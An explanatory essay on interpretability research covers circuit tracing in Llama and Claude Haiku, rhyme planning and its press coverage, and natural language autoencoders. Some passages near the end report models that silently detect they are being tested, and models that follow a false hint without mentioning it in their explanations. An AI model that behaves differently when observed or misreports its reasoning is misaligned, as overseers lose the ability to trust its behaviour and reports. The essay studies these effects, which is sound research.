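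They also traced the Dallas question in the version of Llama trained for conversation and found 257 neurons with a large effect. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", much like Anthropic's boxes for Haiku. Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Some labels fit loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

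The commenter on Drori's post suspects that recent circuits of neurons may benefit from the same cancelling effects as pruned ones, but has not checked. Arora and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem because it ranks neurons by estimated effect and keeps the top ones, rather than adjusting the selection until the answer comes out right.

### Carrying an explanation back to the original

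An explanation of an altered model starts as a hypothesis about the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed that matching the original's outputs adds little support. Better support comes from testing a prediction in the original, provided the altered model's training didn't build that prediction in.

OpenAI tried to make such tests possible by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and connecting the two with "bridges". A bridge before every attention and MLP layer translates activations between the models. Training also rewarded matching the dense model's usual predictions when a run started in one model, crossed a bridge and finished in the other.

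In the first experiment, the researchers changed the number in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In the second, a similar change made the dense model more likely to predict a colon at the end of a line of code, but the effect was weaker. The researchers call these results preliminary. The results suggest that the dense model also stores the type of quotation mark, but they aren't evidence that it computes the type with the same few neurons.

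A circuit for nested lists led to a more impressive prediction. The sparse model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and closes the list with two brackets instead of one if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket, as if it were flat. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

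Researchers didn't use the dense models to find the circuit, so the failure of those models is evidence that the explanation is informative about them too. It doesn't prove that they take an average, because other ways of tracking brackets might also get worse on long lists. To find out, researchers would have to look for the average inside a dense model and change it.

*Sparse Transformer* shows how a sparse account might relate to a dense model. The researchers trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers with 8,192. Each dense neuron drew mostly on about 150 sparse ones, often with unrelated meanings, and its weights partly resembled a weighted average of theirs. A description in terms of sparse neurons is therefore partly true of this dense layer, but the layer had learned by copying the sparse one. It is still a hypothesis that ordinary models are compressed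 versions of some sparse network.

None of this matters if people use the altered model itself, because the explanation then describes the model that gives the answers. But weight-sparse models take so much compute that they are unlikely to replace the most capable systems. Condensation takes less compute, but it covers one behaviour at a time and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a median of 9% on unseen articles.

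## What readers take from a simplified explanation

Most people who hear about a mechanistic explanation see only a one-sentence summary, without the graph or the scores. One of the best-known summaries, that Claude plans its rhymes, comes from the same study of Claude 3.5 Haiku as the Dallas diagram.

### The evidence for "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after the first line, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". Those features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, because a language model writes one token at a time.

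The researchers tested this in Haiku itself. They suppressed both candidates and activated a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time, and the last word changed only when they did this at the line break. In the graph, the "rabbit" features also promote comparison features, which lead to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku chose wording that led up to "habit" instead. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

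The change to "like" is the best evidence of planning, because a model that only stored a possible rhyme would not need to adapt the words before it. The 70% figure shows that Haiku can use such a feature when someone supplies it, but gives little evidence of how often Haiku has one of its own. The injected word also overrode the rhyme. For example, after a line ending in "light", Haiku wrote one ending in "green". One of the published success cases for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

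Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku planned the rhyme in this couplet, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed the features. The researchers call their case studies existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and describe the selection as "undoubtedly a biased sample". The case studies are all successes, while the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

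*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives partial support from other models, the Qwen-3 family with up to 14 billion parameters. Under its definition, a model plans if it represents a future word, and that representation both causes it to write the word later and shapes the words in between. On rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

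### From the paper to the press

News outlets kept the couplet and a surprising amount of the evidence. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that Claude began considering rhymes at the line break. THE Journal's *AI 'Microscope' Reveals the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (2025) reports that the rhyme changed to "habit" when the researchers removed "rabbit". Fast Company Middle East included the subtler point that Claude chose earlier words to set up the ending.

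A finding about one couplet became a claim about how Claude writes poetry, as in The Decoder's headline *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*. Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, also generalized, telling VentureBeat that such planning is "probably happening all over the place". The researchers are more careful in the paper, where they suspect that similar mechanisms exist beyond their examples but "cannot guarantee it". Anthropic's article for general readers introduced the result with the question "Does Claude plan its rhymes?" The most accurate answer would be that it did in about half the poems the researchers tried.

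When these accounts kept the paper's limits, they stated them in general terms. The Decoder wrote that the method offers "a limited view" of the model, and the newsletter item *Language model mysteries revealed* noted that it captures only part of the computation. By contrast, Kahn (2025), in Fortune's *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, reported a claimed breakthrough in understanding "exactly how" language models work. A general warning is better than none, but it applies equally to the paper's strongest and weakest results. The phrase "in about half the poems" adds only five words and lets readers judge how far to trust the poetry result.

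### Experiments on readers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures what people conclude about a model from a circuit diagram, so we have to rely on studies of other kinds of explanation.

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices such as zippers and cylinder locks. The participants, 16 graduate students in the first study, rated their understanding lower after writing out step by step how some of the devices work. People were much less overconfident about facts, procedures and stories, and most overconfident about devices with visible mechanisms. The finding may well apply to readers of circuit diagrams, which make a mechanism look visible, but the participants were judging knowledge they already had rather than an explanation they had just read.

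In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested how people judge explanations. They wrote good explanations of 18 psychological phenomena and bad ones that merely restated the phenomenon, each with and without a statement about the brain that added nothing to the argument. The irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to 81 people without training and to 22 students on a neuroscience course, but not to 48 experts.

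Later experiments mostly support the result and suggest why it occurs. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque et al., 2015) found the effect again in students, and found that adding pictures of brains made no further difference. *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (Hopkins et al., 2016) found that people generally prefer explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes, even when the reference is irrelevant. An account of a chatbot's answer in terms of its features is this kind of explanation. Comparisons with the brain might add to the appeal. THE Journal, for example, described the interventions as similar to stimulating parts of the brain.

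Technical training doesn't always keep people from misreading explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two tools that show how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. They observed 11 participants working on a dataset with deliberate faults, such as missing ages replaced by the average, and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some used the charts to explain away results that should have made them suspicious.

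These studies make it likely that some readers overrate what they learn from a circuit diagram, but we can't tell from them how many do or by how much. A simple, direct test would be to show one group the Dallas diagram and another the same diagram with the direct route from Dallas to Austin added, then ask both what would happen if Haiku lost its Texas features. If readers take the shorter diagram for the whole mechanism, the first group should be more confident that Haiku could no longer answer "Austin".

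### Explanations in ordinary English

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers returned to the rabbit couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a method whose output needs no diagram. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models, both built from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the model's activity at one layer and one token and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only these passages and tries to recover the original activity. Training rewards the pair for coming close, which the researchers measure as

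fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activity)

A value of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than the average. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A passage can score well without being true or even readable. The readable style comes from an earlier stage of training, when both models learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that produced each pattern of activity. The researchers asked Claude to describe what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". A penalty then keeps the verbaliser's wording close to the style of these summaries.

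The passages for Opus 4.6 at the line break in the couplet repeatedly mention a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the activity of Opus 4.6. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and most lines ended in "mouse" or "house". They reported a success rate of roughly 50%, and some of the lines were garbled. This extends the rhyme finding to a second Claude model, though only for the same couplet. It is weaker evidence than the change to "like" in Haiku, because the edited text contained the word "mouse" and adding the difference may simply have made that word more likely.

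The passages that mention the rabbit also quote "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Such inventions are common. For Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, about 64% of claims about general themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to read for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and confirm what they find with another method.

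### Identifying an activity without explaining it

Readers can easily catch invented quotations by checking the prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* focuses on claims about what the model is doing, which readers can't look up. Suppose a passage links an activity to apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may find the right activity from the mention of apologetic words alone, in which case the claim about the model's choice could be false or missing with little effect on the score.

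Experiments suggest that an autoencoder that describes a model's activity in text can reconstruct that activity well even when its descriptions are poor. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system, built by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activity among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the system can convert activity to text and back, not that the descriptions are good. In a harsher test on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, researchers replaced the summaries used in early training with deliberately implausible ones. The finished autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. The normal version's claims were plausible only 7.6% of the time, so neither was reliable. Results for larger models may differ.

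Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some connection between the reconstruction score and whether a passage's claims were true. Deleting a true claim from a passage usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the pattern was noisy, and they tested it only on claims about the prompt.

Their advice to confirm findings by other means is sensible, but hard to follow where the method would be most useful. One of its main uses is to detect when a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't mention this. In its public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company wrote that the method indicates such awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. The technical paper explains how the researchers arrived at such figures. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the whole response if the passage for any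 one of them referred to a test. They call this rule arbitrary and warn that a figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. If only 0.6% of passages mentioned a test by accident, the share of responses counted would be

1 − 0.994^50 ≈ 0.26

Accidents can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic reports a rate of less than 1% for ordinary conversations on its website. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same. These results suggest that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they don't show that it is a belief. One passage that the researchers counted as awareness is just "Consistent with swebench task format", which might only describe the text.

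*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* blames Anthropic's announcement, subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", for news reports that the method reveals models' actual thoughts. This is only partly fair. The announcement states that the explanations can be wrong and that claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify than claims about the text. The technical paper also describes cases where Claude "believed" that it was under evaluation.

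Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, later showed that the passages contain real information. They asked Qwen3-8B questions such as what an essay writer's native language was. For almost every wording of these questions, the model did better when it read the passages than when it read the text itself. With longer training, however, the passages became less informative about some matters even as reconstruction improved. Rewarding true statements about the text near the end of training reduced false claims, but doing this from the start made the passages vague. An explanation should settle questions such as whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, but none of their changes clearly helped the passages do this.

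Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the training target so that their system predicts the range of activities that would fit a passage, rather than a single one. They report that this limits the growth of invented details in three families of open models.

### Why publish simple stories at all

Short accounts have advantages beyond the philosophical case for leaving out details that make no difference. Lindsey and colleagues published an interactive version of their graphs, but they admit that it takes time to learn, and they wrote the paper so that readers wouldn't need it. If almost nobody can read a graph, it does little to correct a misleading summary. They also argue that case studies are the best test of a new method, just as people judge a microscope by what they discover with it.

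A simplified explanation can also be useful without being right in every detail, if researchers treat it as a lead and check it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's passages suggested that, long before it replied, the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

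### Better ways to report an explanation

The most useful addition to a short account would be a statement of what would prove it wrong. For the rhyme finding, this could be a small table:

| Claim | What would count against it | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku has candidate rhymes at the line break | Changing them leaves the last word the same | The last word changed |
| The candidate shapes earlier words | Suppressing "rabbit" leaves the wording the same | The wording changed to suit "habit" |
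| Haiku generally plans its rhymes | Many poems have no candidates at the line break | Candidates in about half the poems |

The last row shows that the general claim in the headlines has much weaker support than the claim about the couplet. It doesn't refute the general claim, since the transcoder may have missed some candidates.

A test also needs a suitable control. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes that researchers report only the part of an effect that exceeds a matched control:

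specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the control

Eftekharizadeh studied models that follow a false hint and then rarely mention it when they explain their answer. In the most promising case, he found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to carry the hint. Changing it affected the explanation more than changing a random direction did. But when he repeated the whole procedure with the hint labels scrambled, the resulting direction still produced 61–76% of the effect, so a random direction had been too easy a comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a random direction as the control in an experiment where they edited "reward" to "penalty", so a stricter control would be worthwhile there too. Eftekharizadeh says researchers should call a claim that fails its control "not established" rather than false.

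Researchers should score the explanation that readers see. Ameisen and colleagues count deleted nodes as error when they score a pruned graph, and researchers could do the same for the final diagram, whose sufficiency nobody has measured. Even a low score would let readers compare diagrams. A single score for a prose explanation doesn't show which of its claims are supported. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim separately, but only for whether it is true of the activity, not whether it describes what the model does next.

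*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes printing the words that identify an activity separately from claims about its purpose, along with the error rate for claims that people can check. Claims about purpose would be treated as hypotheses until they passed an intervention test. Researchers could edit a claim and reconstruct the activity from both versions, as in the mouse experiment. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score did not support the claim. If it changes, they can add the difference to the model's activity and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.

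A diagram should mark what it leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues did this for one example, in which Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. After a simple diagram, they show a fuller one for French and note that the simple version omits a group of features for predicting a size. They also note that a crucial step runs through attention, which their method can't trace. They report that 20 of the 27 features in the shared boxes were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Printing those two numbers beside the boxes would show readers how much of the mechanism the languages share.
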